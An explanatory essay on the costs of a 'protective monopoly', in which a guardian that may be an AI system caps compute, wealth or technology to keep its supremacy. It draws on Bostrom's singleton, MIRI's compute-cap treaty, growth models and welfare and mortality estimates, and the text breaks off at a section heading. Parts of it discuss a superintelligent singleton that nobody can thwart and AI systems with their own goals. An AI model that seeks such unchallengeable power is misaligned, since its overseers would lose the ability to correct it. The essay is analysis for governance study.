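# What capping growth to preserve a protective monopoly would cost

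## What is a protective monopoly, and why might it cap growth?

A protective monopoly is a hypothetical world order in which one guardian, which might be a state, an institution or an AI system, has just enough power to prevent catastrophe and stop any rival from displacing it, and otherwise leaves people alone. The idea comes from a debate about how humanity could live with technologies powerful enough to destroy civilisation. If rivals draw their strength from computing power, wealth and technology, the guardian may have to limit the growth of all three for everyone but itself to keep its position. This enforced limit, called a growth cap, would make people safer but deprive them of income, medicine and knowledge they would otherwise have had, and those losses could outweigh the added safety.

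### The singleton and its minimal form

The parent concept is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

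A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody is strong enough to thwart. Bostrom also counts a moral code, if enough people adopt it and enforce it on one another. All of these can solve coordination problems that a world of independent powers cannot, such as arms races or a scramble for space that burns up the resources everyone is after. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, and if it merely stagnates, no competitor can overtake it. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

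The idea of a protective monopoly comes from a passage in his note, where he suggests that a superintelligent singleton might go almost unnoticed in daily life, acting "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security. The guardian of a protective monopoly is that enforcer. It has both of the powers in the definition but uses them only to prevent catastrophe and the rise of rivals. It has no economic plan and no opinion on how anyone should live.

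Writers on AI strategy have since described similar arrangements. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one in which the first state to build superintelligence forcibly stops every other AI programme, and in exchange promises not to interfere in other countries' affairs and shares the peaceful benefits. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) discuss a similar American project and say its ultimate goal should be a stable world order with time for careful reflection. They do not endorse the project, because they think advanced AI systems will probably have their own goals, so a state that tries to use them to gain supremacy may be making a fundamental mistake.

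It is hard to call a growth cap "subtle", though, because people would notice a guardian that decided how many chips a country could own or how rich it could become. So why would a minimal guardian impose one?

### What the guardian is for

The usual case for having a guardian is the vulnerable world hypothesis. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably intercept individuals preparing illegal acts, no mechanism reliably solves global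 coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves.

Black balls could come in several kinds:

- A technology might let small groups cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.
- It might give powerful states strong reasons to use weapons that devastate civilisation, for example by making it safe to strike first.
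- It might tempt a great many people into small harms that add up to ruin, as a much worse version of global warming would.
- It might carry a hidden risk, so that the discovery itself sets off the disaster by accident.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade, which is well short of extinction. A protective monopoly that prevents devastation on that scale is worth a good deal, but one that prevents an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects) might be worth vastly more. In its basic form, the hypothesis implies a risk of devastation but not necessarily of existential catastrophe.

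Bostrom's remedy is better policing within states and effective governance between them, not a general stop to growth. Halting technology altogether would require nearly ending inventive activity everywhere, and Bostrom thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers to slow particular dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research into laser enrichment of uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs becoming much easier to build. The vulnerable world hypothesis therefore gives a reason to want a guardian but very little reason to want a broad growth cap. The argument for the cap has to come from the guardian's other task, staying in charge.

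### From supremacy to caps

The argument runs as follows.

1. The guardian must be able to defeat any challenger, or any coalition of challengers. If it cannot, it is not a singleton.
2. Supremacy is relative. What counts is the guardian's strength compared with that of its strongest potential challenger, and an absolute amount of power guarantees nothing.
3. Challengers grow stronger as they gain compute (the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, and the calculations done on them), wealth and technology.
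4. A minimal guardian does not grow to match. It holds just enough power for its task, and others may have accepted it precisely because it promised not to expand.
5. If the challengers grow and the guardian does not, its lead shrinks until somebody can beat it.
6. The guardian must therefore limit the growth of the others, and must start while it is still strong enough to make the limit stick.

A guardian that stops growing can lose a large lead within decades. If it is ten times as strong as its nearest rival, and the rival's strength grows by 3% a year, the rival catches up in about 78 years. At 7% a year, the rival catches up in about 34 years.

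Steps 1 and 2 are nearly true by definition. Step 3 has some support in the literature on AI rivalry. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the general point that nobody can advance economic productivity, military capability or science without affecting competitive positions. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) regard superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, and write that its sole possessor might overwhelm other nations as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. If they are right, a rival far behind in conventional arms could close the gap in one jump, provided it had the chips.

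But growth that affects competitive positions need not threaten a guardian with a large lead. A country that doubles its output of rice, films and hip replacements gains some strategic weight, but probably not much. Bostrom wrote in the 2005 note that an agency with a decisive lead could stop others catching up "especially in technological areas essential for its security", which is a narrower claim than the argument for a growth cap needs. It would justify a guardian in controlling a list of technologies, but not obviously in limiting anyone's income.

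Step 4 is also weak. The definition of a singleton includes the power to tax, and a guardian that took a fixed share of a growing world economy could grow as fast as everyone else and keep its lead without a cap. (Whether such a guardian would still be "minimal" is debatable.) It could also monitor people instead of limiting growth. Bostrom calculates that if continuous monitoring cost about $140 per person per year, everyone in the world could be monitored for less than 1% of world GDP. Most people would find that repellent whatever the price, but it is an alternative to a cap.

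However, the guardian may be unable to tell in advance which technologies matter. General-purpose ones such as AI feed into nearly everything, and a guardian that guesses wrong may not get a second try. The step from supremacy to caps therefore remains disputed. It is a premise here because the question of what a cap costs arises only if somebody has a reason to impose one.

### Kinds of cap

A cap on growth can limit compute, technology or wealth. Compute is the easiest to cap because advanced chips are expensive, specialised and made in few places, so inspectors can find them far more easily than software. Capping technology requires someone to decide what people in laboratories may research. Capping wealth is the least targeted option, since it limits health care and food production along with anything that might help a rival.

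Caps also differ in form. The guardian might limit the level others may reach, or let them grow forever but no faster than a given rate. It might instead limit each rival to a share, say a tenth, of what the guardian has.

The cost of each form of cap depends on compounding, which is growth on top of earlier growth. An income of 100 that grows by 2% a year reaches 269 after fifty years and 724 after a hundred. If it gained only 2 each year, it would reach 300 after a hundred. Suppose 2% growth is the baseline, meaning the path the world would follow without caps. A growth limit of 1% a year would then leave income at 270 after a century, a loss of almost two thirds. A ceiling at today's level would leave it at 100, a loss of 86%. A limit on share would cost the others nothing if the guardian also grew by 2% a year, but it would become a ceiling on level if the guardian did not grow.

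A ceiling on the level of income is the most expensive form of cap in the long run, because it forgoes each year's growth and all the later growth that would have built on it. But a ceiling far above the present level costs nothing until the world gets near it, which might take decades. A ceiling on one input, such as the size of AI training runs, still lets income grow in other ways, so it costs only what that input would have added.

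The losses from a cap also depend on whether it binds everyone or only potential rivals, as chip export controls do. The narrower cap probably loses less in the short run. But a potential rival is anyone who could become strong enough to challenge the guardian, and more countries and companies fit that description as the world gets richer. People elsewhere also lose when the guardian holds back a country with many good laboratories, because they go without the inventions those laboratories would have produced. The greatest losses would come from a permanent ceiling on everyone's level of wealth and technology, and far smaller ones from limiting the compute of a few strong states relative to a guardian that is itself growing.

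### A compute cap in detail

The most detailed published example of a compute cap is a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until it can be built safely.

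The cap works through the number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI model:

| What the draft covers | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training runs below 10^22 operations | Free, with no oversight |
| Training runs from 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| Training runs above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of existing models above 10^23 | Banned |
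| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a processor for data centres. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limits on chips and operations complement each other because sixteen such chips need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and 730 days to perform 10^24, long enough that somebody might notice.

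This is a low ceiling on the level of computation. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* (2025) estimates that a run at the upper threshold would cost around a million dollars, and that DeepSeek-R1, which was already near the frontier, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The team chose the figure because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need, and it accepts that too low a threshold would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". Scher and colleagues cite arms control as a precedent for ceilings below the existing level. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships.

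The draft restricts some research as well as compute, because a cap on compute alone would not last. The 2026 version of the paper by Scher and colleagues uses an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and fall below the threshold for monitoring. The restrictions cover research on more capable or cheaper training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, on kinds of AI other than machine learning, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. A guardian with a narrow cap should expect the same pressure to widen it.

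The agreement would still allow much AI work, however. The coalition could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even for training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The draft also encourages research on applications such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. Chip production would continue, and people could keep using every model that exists when the agreement takes effect, however much computation went into it. The draft would therefore halt advances at the frontier but preserve most of AI's current economic value. The exemption for existing models rests on an August 2025 judgement that running them could not do much to advance superintelligence. Once models can automate a substantial part of AI research, the authors say, governments would have to control their use as well as their training, which would be more intrusive and presumably more expensive.

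The authors acknowledge that the plan forgoes beneficial AI capabilities, gives up the American lead, imposes costs on industry and financial markets, and opens some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. They do not quantify any of these drawbacks.

The draft treaty between states would not create a singleton. It aims at safety from a technology rather than the supremacy of any state. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a council, initially of the United States and China, that decides by consensus, and any member state can withdraw on twelve months' notice. The coalition can respond to violations with sanctions and, in the extreme, with targeted cyber or military action, but no single agency stands above the two powers. Most importantly, the cap binds the states that enforce it, whereas a protective monopoly would exempt its guardian.

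The authors conceded in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. World leaders have since called for pacing and coordination at the United Nations. In September 2026, Aguirre (2026) welcomed those calls in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, and asked for practical solutions to go with them.

### Putting risk and delay into numbers

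Anyone who wants to compare the price of a cap with its benefit needs two more rates besides the rate of growth.

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. It is easy to underestimate how much small rates add up. With a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37%. If a cap halved the hazard to 0.5%, the chance would rise to 61%. The whole benefit of a protective monopoly is an increase in the chance of survival like this one, but the hazard rate can't be measured directly, with or without the cap.

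The discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. At 3% a year, $100 that arrives in fifty years counts for about $23 now. Some people discount because they are impatient, and others because they expect their descendants to be richer and need the money less. The second reason fits poorly with a cap on wealth, which would limit how rich those descendants could become.

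Discounting counteracts compounding. If income is capped at today's level when it would otherwise have grown by 2% a year for ever, the yearly loss keeps growing. At a discount rate of 3%, the later losses shrink fast enough that the total comes to about 69 times today's annual income. At a discount rate of 1%, the sum grows without limit. The hazard rate also reduces the expected loss. If there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive, the expected value of future income shrinks by 1% a year for that reason alone, and some of the income the cap appears to forgo is income that nobody would have lived to spend.

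## How much prosperity would a cap forgo?

A permanent freeze at today's level would forgo the sevenfold rise in consumption per person that a century of 2% growth would bring. That rate is a natural baseline because average income in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A freeze would hold the average American's consumption at about $40,000 a year, instead of letting it rise to about $290,000 in today's money after another century of growth at that rate.

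A loss of $250,000 per person per year reduces wellbeing by less than it reduces income, because people who already have plenty of money gain less from each extra dollar. The size of the difference depends on how quickly we assume the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer.

### From income to welfare

Economists convert consumption into wellbeing with a utility function. The standard one gives the utility u that a person gets from a year in which they consume an amount c:

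u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

When γ (gamma) is 1, the fraction is undefined, so economists use u(c) = ū + log c, where log is the natural logarithm.

γ measures the curvature of the function, or how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The value of one more dollar is proportional to c^(−γ). If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them as before when γ = 1, a quarter as much when γ = 2, and an eighth as much when γ = 3. With γ = 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 units, whether from $40,000 to $80,000 or from $4 million to $8 million. With γ = 2, the first doubling from today's level adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the one after that 0.125. All the doublings that could ever happen add up to 1.

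The other term, ū, sets the value of being alive at all, on a scale where death counts as zero. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) infers it from the value that economists put on avoiding small risks of death. For a 40-year-old American with forty years left, that value is around $10 million, or $250,000 per year of life. This is about six times what the average American consumes in a year. If today's consumption is set to 1, utility today is therefore 6, so ū is 6 under log utility and 7 when γ = 2.

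With those numbers, anyone can work out what growth adds to a year of life:

| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (today, or a freeze) | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 7.2 (a century of 2% growth) | 7.98 (+33%) | 6.86 (+14%) |
| 55 | 10.01 (+67%) | 6.98 (+16%) |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7.00 (+17%) |

The 55-fold rise comes from Jones's work on how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. Growth of 10% a year would produce it in forty years, while growth of 2% would take two centuries. The rise is roughly as large as the gap in living standards between the United States and the least developed countries.

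Curvature therefore limits the loss. If γ = 2, the consumption lost to a freeze is never worth more than a sixth of people's present yearly utility, however rich they would otherwise have become. Most of that loss comes from the first century of ordinary growth, which raises consumption about sevenfold, and any further growth adds at most 0.14 units. Under log utility the loss has no limit, but it grows slowly, since consumption must rise 400-fold to double today's utility.

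This limit applies only to consumption. Longer lives add more years at full value, so the loss from forgone medical progress can be much larger than the table shows. The calibration also suits rich countries far better than poor ones. With γ = 2, utility falls to zero at a seventh of American consumption, about $5,700 a year, and the formula implies that anyone poorer would be better off dead. Many people live on less and plainly do not think so. A guardian that used this function to evaluate a worldwide cap would get absurd answers for them.

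### What people would pay to keep growing

The consumption-equivalent cost is the share of their consumption that people would give up every year from now on to avoid the freeze. It is a better measure than a comparison of one year with another, which leaves out the years in between.

The calculation adds up the utility of every future year, discounted at a rate ρ (rho). This rate applies to wellbeing, not money, so it should exclude the lower value of money to richer descendants, which γ already accounts for.

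Under log utility, with a constant population and today's consumption set at 1, the derivation has four steps.

1. Under a freeze, everyone gets ū each year. The discounted total is ū/ρ.
2. If consumption grows at rate g, it reaches e^(gt) after t years, and the logarithm of that is gt. Yearly utility is ū + gt, and the discounted total is ū/ρ + g/ρ².
3. If people keep growth but give up a share λ of their consumption each year, yearly utility is ū + log(1−λ) + gt. The total is [ū + log(1−λ)]/ρ + g/ρ².
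4. People are indifferent when the totals in steps 1 and 3 are equal. Then log(1−λ) = −g/ρ, so λ = 1 − e^(−g/ρ).

With growth and discounting both at 2%, λ is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The average American would accept a cut of that size tomorrow, from $40,000 a year to about $15,000, so long as growth continued, even though it would take fifty years to get back to $40,000.

The value of life, ū, drops out of the calculation, but the discount rate matters a great deal. The answer rises to 86% at a discount rate of 1% and falls to 39% at 4%. Curvature matters less. With γ = 2, the same steps give λ = g/(ρ + g), which is 50% when g = ρ.

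Avoiding a loss worth half of all consumption raises yearly utility by no more than a sixth, because most of the value of a year comes from being alive. Under log utility and 2% rates, the freeze removes only 14% of the total discounted wellbeing that the growing world would have had, and with γ = 2 it removes about 8%. The share of consumption is the natural measure for comparing economic policies, but it is misleading for comparing a cap with a catastrophe, because extinction takes away all of people's wellbeing and not just what they consume.

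### How fast would the world grow without a cap?

These figures are all based on an assumed growth rate of 2%. But a guardian would most likely impose a cap because of AI, which might change that rate.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the most detailed case for a modest effect. It models production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can perform. The crucial number is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, low enough to make every task essential. For example, a hospital with infinitely fast computers but no nurses could treat few patients. They call the scarce tasks "weak links" because they limit output however good machines get at everything else.

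A simple formula shows how much weak links matter. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share s of the economy, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinite productivity there would add less than 1% to output. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at a third of GDP, and infinite productivity there would add a little under a fifth. These modest results depend heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75, infinite productivity in cognitive work would more than triple output, and at σ = 1 output would be infinite.

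In their account of past growth, a firm automates a task when a machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. In American private business since 1950, the productivity of machines at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of workers at theirs.

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that automation stopped spreading in 1950, when machines did about a third of tasks. Machines could still improve at those tasks at the historical pace, but could not take on new ones. Total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain, would then have risen by around 12% between 1950 and 2023 instead of around 140%. Its annual growth would have been less than 0.2% instead of 1.2%, a loss of at least 87%.

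On this evidence, a guardian that let everyone go on improving the machines they have and forbade only new uses would forgo nearly as much prosperity as one that banned productivity growth altogether.

The 87% is shaky, though. Jones and Tonetti used an AI research tool, OpenAI's Deep Research, to find out which tasks machines did in each decade, and they call this measurement "heroic". With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss falls to 57%. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), put automation's share of past growth at around half. The exercise also assumes that inventors would have carried on as before, but some of them would surely have worked harder on the old tasks once the new ones were off limits. Even with productivity almost flat, Americans could have grown richer by saving, building more machines and getting more education.

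When Jones and Tonetti run their model forward, automation produces ideas, and ideas produce more automation. They simulate two futures:

- In the first, machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole. Growth speeds up so gradually that it reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.
- In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% by 2030, and incomes become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

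Nobody expects infinite income. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. The growth figures are also still changing. In slides for a talk in May, Jones (2026) put growth at 2.6% in the slow case and up to 13% in the fast one.

If the slow future is right, a cap that stopped AI but left everything else alone would prevent an acceleration worth only 13% of income by 2060, but it could also reduce ordinary growth. Electricity, antibiotics, transistors and the internet did not raise American growth above 2%, though Jones raises the possibility that growth would have slowed without them. If AI is the next invention in that line, stopping it would also forgo some of that 2%.

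### The case for explosive growth

Some economists and many AI researchers think these forecasts are far too low. They expect growth to become explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising.

The Bayesian Investor blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. In Jones and Tonetti's analysis, growth is slow because only people can do some tasks, such as rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten. The blogger expects robots with general human-level skills around the end of this decade, which would leave bottlenecks such as energy supply. The blogger also objects that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

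Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model's structure. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks, where it is most profitable. The model also doesn't separate AI research from other research, so AI cannot speed up its own improvement in particular. It omits digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment and relieve the shortage of human labour. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

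Other models allow for some of this. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two feedback loops. Better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and just 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point where output becomes infinite. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), runaway growth occurs even when people and machines start out as complements, because more capital and more data each widen the range of tasks machines can do, until human labour hardly matters.

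*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) examines the pace of AI research using a quantity r, which exceeds 1 when automated research labour grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Historical estimates of r for three areas of AI research fall between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The gains from automating AI research are still below the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but newer systems are probably getting close.

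Ten times faster progress in AI would not by itself mean ten times faster growth in GDP. In their review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to do all the work of production would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also predicts an eventual explosion, but questions how soon it would come, because a million new researchers would speed up progress only if there were a million useful things to do at the same time.

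So the dispute is largely about whether machines will soon take over the last human tasks, especially the physical ones. Progress in software cannot settle that. But a model fitted to seventy years in which machines never learned general skills is weak evidence about a period in which they do, so the critics are right to give it less weight.

Forecasters mostly remain cautious. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual growth for the United States, compared with about 1.7% in long-run official and private forecasts. Economists gave an average probability of 14% to a "rapid" scenario with highly capable AI and robots by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the same title. Annual growth in that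 scenario would be 3.5%, which would make the American economy 25% larger by 2050 than growth of 2.5% would.

The next table shows how the loss from a cap depends on the choice of baseline. It applies the earlier formulas to a permanent freeze at today's level, discounts wellbeing at 2% a year, and assumes that each growth rate lasts for ever.

| Growth without the cap | Consumption people would give up, γ = 1 | Consumption people would give up, γ = 2 | Wellbeing lost, γ = 1 | Wellbeing lost, γ = 2 |
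|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 63% | 50% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| 2.5% | 71% | 56% | 17.2% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 99% | 83% | 45.5% | 12.2% |
| Infinite income at once | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14.3% |

If γ = 2, even the most extreme growth forecast less than doubles the estimated loss of wellbeing, whereas under log utility the estimate depends heavily on the forecast. Estimating the loss from a cap therefore requires knowing how much extra income improves the wellbeing of people who are already rich.

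### Would people miss the growth?

Post-growth economists think a cap would forgo very little prosperity. Post-growth covers schools of thought that reject rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that once people's needs are met, more income does not significantly improve their wellbeing, while economic activity keeps using up energy and materials. They conclude that economies should "satisfice", which means reaching several thresholds at once (enough health, education and so on, within environmental limits) without pushing any single goal to the extreme.

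For AI, O'Neill and colleagues suggest limits on data centres' energy use, or "compute budgets". They also think that an economy devoted to endless growth makes advanced AI more dangerous, because companies race each other and may train AI systems to pursue growth at humanity's expense. If they are right on both counts, a cap could make people safer with almost no loss of wellbeing, at least in rich countries.

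The best-known evidence for a plateau comes from Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found no plateau in 2021. Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and found that on average happiness keeps rising with income, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine. Among the unhappiest 20% of people, however, it levelled off above $100,000. Even that plateau may be an artefact. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that the three took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study without re-estimating it. Their method also let happiness jump at the threshold, which makes little sense.

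Killingsworth has since studied much richer people. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, he found that happiness keeps rising with income even among them, and he thinks any point where money stops mattering is probably much higher than researchers used to believe. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* finds a similar pattern in how people evaluate their lives. Extra income improves those evaluations most below the global poverty line, and the effect shrinks above it but stays positive.

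The average relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of income goes with about the same rise in happiness. This helps explain why both sides can find support in the data. An extra $10,000 does little for someone who earns $300,000, as post-growth economists would expect. But growth is proportional, so a century at 2% a year doubles the incomes of rich and poor alike nearly three times. A logarithmic relationship also fits γ = 1 better than γ = 2, so it favours the higher estimates of the loss from a freeze. It is only rough evidence about γ, because answers on a happiness scale are not the same as utility, and answers on a scale with a maximum cannot keep rising by equal steps for ever.

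Other evidence is more favorable to O'Neill and colleagues. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* covers nearly 3,000 people at 19 sites, most with cash incomes below $1,000 a year. Their average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, and four sites scored above 8. People can therefore be satisfied with very little money, but those in industrial economies might not be as satisfied if their incomes stopped rising, since small communities may have other things that make up for low incomes. In South Korea, *Understanding Key Predictors of Life Satisfaction in a Nationally Representative Sample* found that life satisfaction barely changed with income above about $76,000 per person, adjusted for prices, though the sample included very few people with the highest incomes. Income groups explained only 7.3% of the differences in life satisfaction.

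All these studies compare richer people with poorer ones, whereas a cap would change everyone's income over time. If people value their income mainly because it is higher than their neighbours', raising everyone's income would not make them happier, so capping it would not make them less happy. The economist Richard Easterlin has long argued that countries do not become happier as they grow, a claim known as the Easterlin paradox. Reason's *More Money Does Buy More Happiness* describes work by three economists who found that growth does raise happiness over time, with no sign of a point where it stops doing so. Easterlin and others still dispute this.

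If Easterlin is right, the form of the cap matters as well as its level. A cap that applied equally to everyone would not change how people compare with their neighbours. A cap that held down only potential rivals, or exempted the guardian's own citizens, would make some people visibly poorer than others, which could hurt them even if growth in general does not make people happier.

Besides a limit, O'Neill and colleagues propose guaranteed jobs, public services, redistribution and shorter working hours, and they want communities to decide democratically how much is enough. Many of these policies replace things that people now get from growth, such as jobs and security. The guardian of a protective monopoly would impose the limit without any of these policies and leave each society to cope with the effects.

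## What would slower science and medicine cost in lives?

An extra year of life keeps its value better than extra income does, so a cap that slows medicine may harm people more than one that only limits what they can buy. The simplest way to estimate the lives lost is to multiply the number of deaths each year by the share that the delayed treatments would have prevented and by the length of the delay in years.

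About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), or 62 million a year. Suppose advances that would prevent one in ten of these deaths arrive ten years late because of a cap. An extra 6.2 million people would die in each of those years, 62 million in total. Under a permanent cap, the advances would never arrive, and the toll would keep growing by 6.2 million a year.

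The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, and the number of lives cut short is proportional to it. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure every disease and restore old people to youthful health. If it prevented nine deaths in ten, the same delay would cut short about 560 million lives.

Counting deaths also treats a child with malaria and a 90-year-old with pneumonia alike. Medicine can only postpone death, so years of life lost are a better measure. If the people saved would have lived another ten years on average, 62 million early deaths would mean 620 million lost years, or about four weeks for every person now alive. If most were children, the loss could be six times as large. Neither count includes illnesses that rarely kill, such as arthritis.

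Slow uptake of the new treatments would move most of the deaths from a delay to later decades without reducing their number. If the treatments took thirty years to reach everyone, spreading at a steady pace, a ten-year delay would cause only about 10 million extra deaths in its first decade. But the delay would also push back the end of the rollout, so the extra deaths would continue for forty years and total 62 million.

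### What longer lives are worth

To compare lost years with lost income, economists look at how much money people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of dying. In an example from *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006), workers want an extra $500 a year to take a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident. Ten thousand workers then receive an extra $5 million between them, and on average one more of them dies, so the "value of a statistical life" is $5 million. Murphy and Topel use $6.3 million, a figure from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

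They then spread this value over a lifetime, using data on people's earnings, consumption and free time at each age. They estimate that a year of life is worth over $350,000 around age 50 and less than half that by 80. To value a medical advance, they multiply the extra chance of being alive at each age by the value of a year at that age, discount for delay, and add up the results for all Americans, including those not yet born.

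In 2004 dollars, cutting American deaths from all causes by 10% would be worth $18.5 trillion, and cutting cancer deaths by 1% would be worth nearly $500 billion. Both figures assume that the reduction is permanent and starts immediately. At a discount rate of 3.5%, which Murphy and Topel apply to future births, a one-year delay would lose roughly $650 billion of the $18.5 trillion, and a ten-year delay would lose about $5.4 trillion.

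Progress against one disease makes progress against others more valuable, because curing someone's cancer is worth more if they aren't about to die of a heart attack. Murphy and Topel calculate that the fall in American death rates between 1970 and 2000 raised the value of further progress by 18%. A cap that held back all of medicine would therefore do more harm than the sum of its effects on each disease alone.

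These values leave out the cost of developing and providing the treatments. The longer lives that Americans gained between 1970 and 2000 were worth $95 trillion, but the rise in health spending offset about $35 trillion of that. For women over 65, the extra spending exceeded the value of the added years, although Murphy and Topel did not count improvements in the quality of life.

In *The economic value of targeting aging*, Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021) apply the same method to treatments that slow ageing itself. They use a higher value of a statistical life, $11.5 million, and compare several imaginary treatments. One extends life but leaves people in worsening health, like the Struldbruggs in *Gulliver's Travels*. Another keeps people healthy, like Dorian Gray, but doesn't extend their lives. A third slows ageing, which keeps people healthy and extends their lives. They find that an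 extra year of healthy life is always worth more than an extra year of life with health declining as it does now.

Slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $37.6 trillion, of which $29.7 trillion would go to people already alive. Adding ten years would be worth $366.8 trillion, equivalent to about a third of American GDP every year. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, a later paper by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, puts the annual benefit of one extra year at 4–5% of GDP across a range of countries. Gains of this size help explain why Jones found that people should tolerate larger risks from AI if it also lowers mortality.

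The exact figures are not very reliable. An earlier study valued a slowdown in ageing that added 2.2 years at only $7.1 trillion for Americans over 51. When Scott and colleagues matched its discount rate and value of life and counted only people over 50, their own estimate for two years was still $21 trillion. They attribute the remaining gap to the earlier study's assumption that the improvement arrives gradually. More importantly, no treatment is known to slow human ageing, so these estimates value a benefit that may not be achievable.

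Both methods also measure what people would pay, which gives more weight to the rich. In Murphy and Topel's model, the value of a year of life rises even faster than income. A guardian that applied such figures worldwide would value a year of an American's life at many times a year of a Malawian's, and few people would defend using that to decide who gets to live longer.

### How much medicine depends on what is capped

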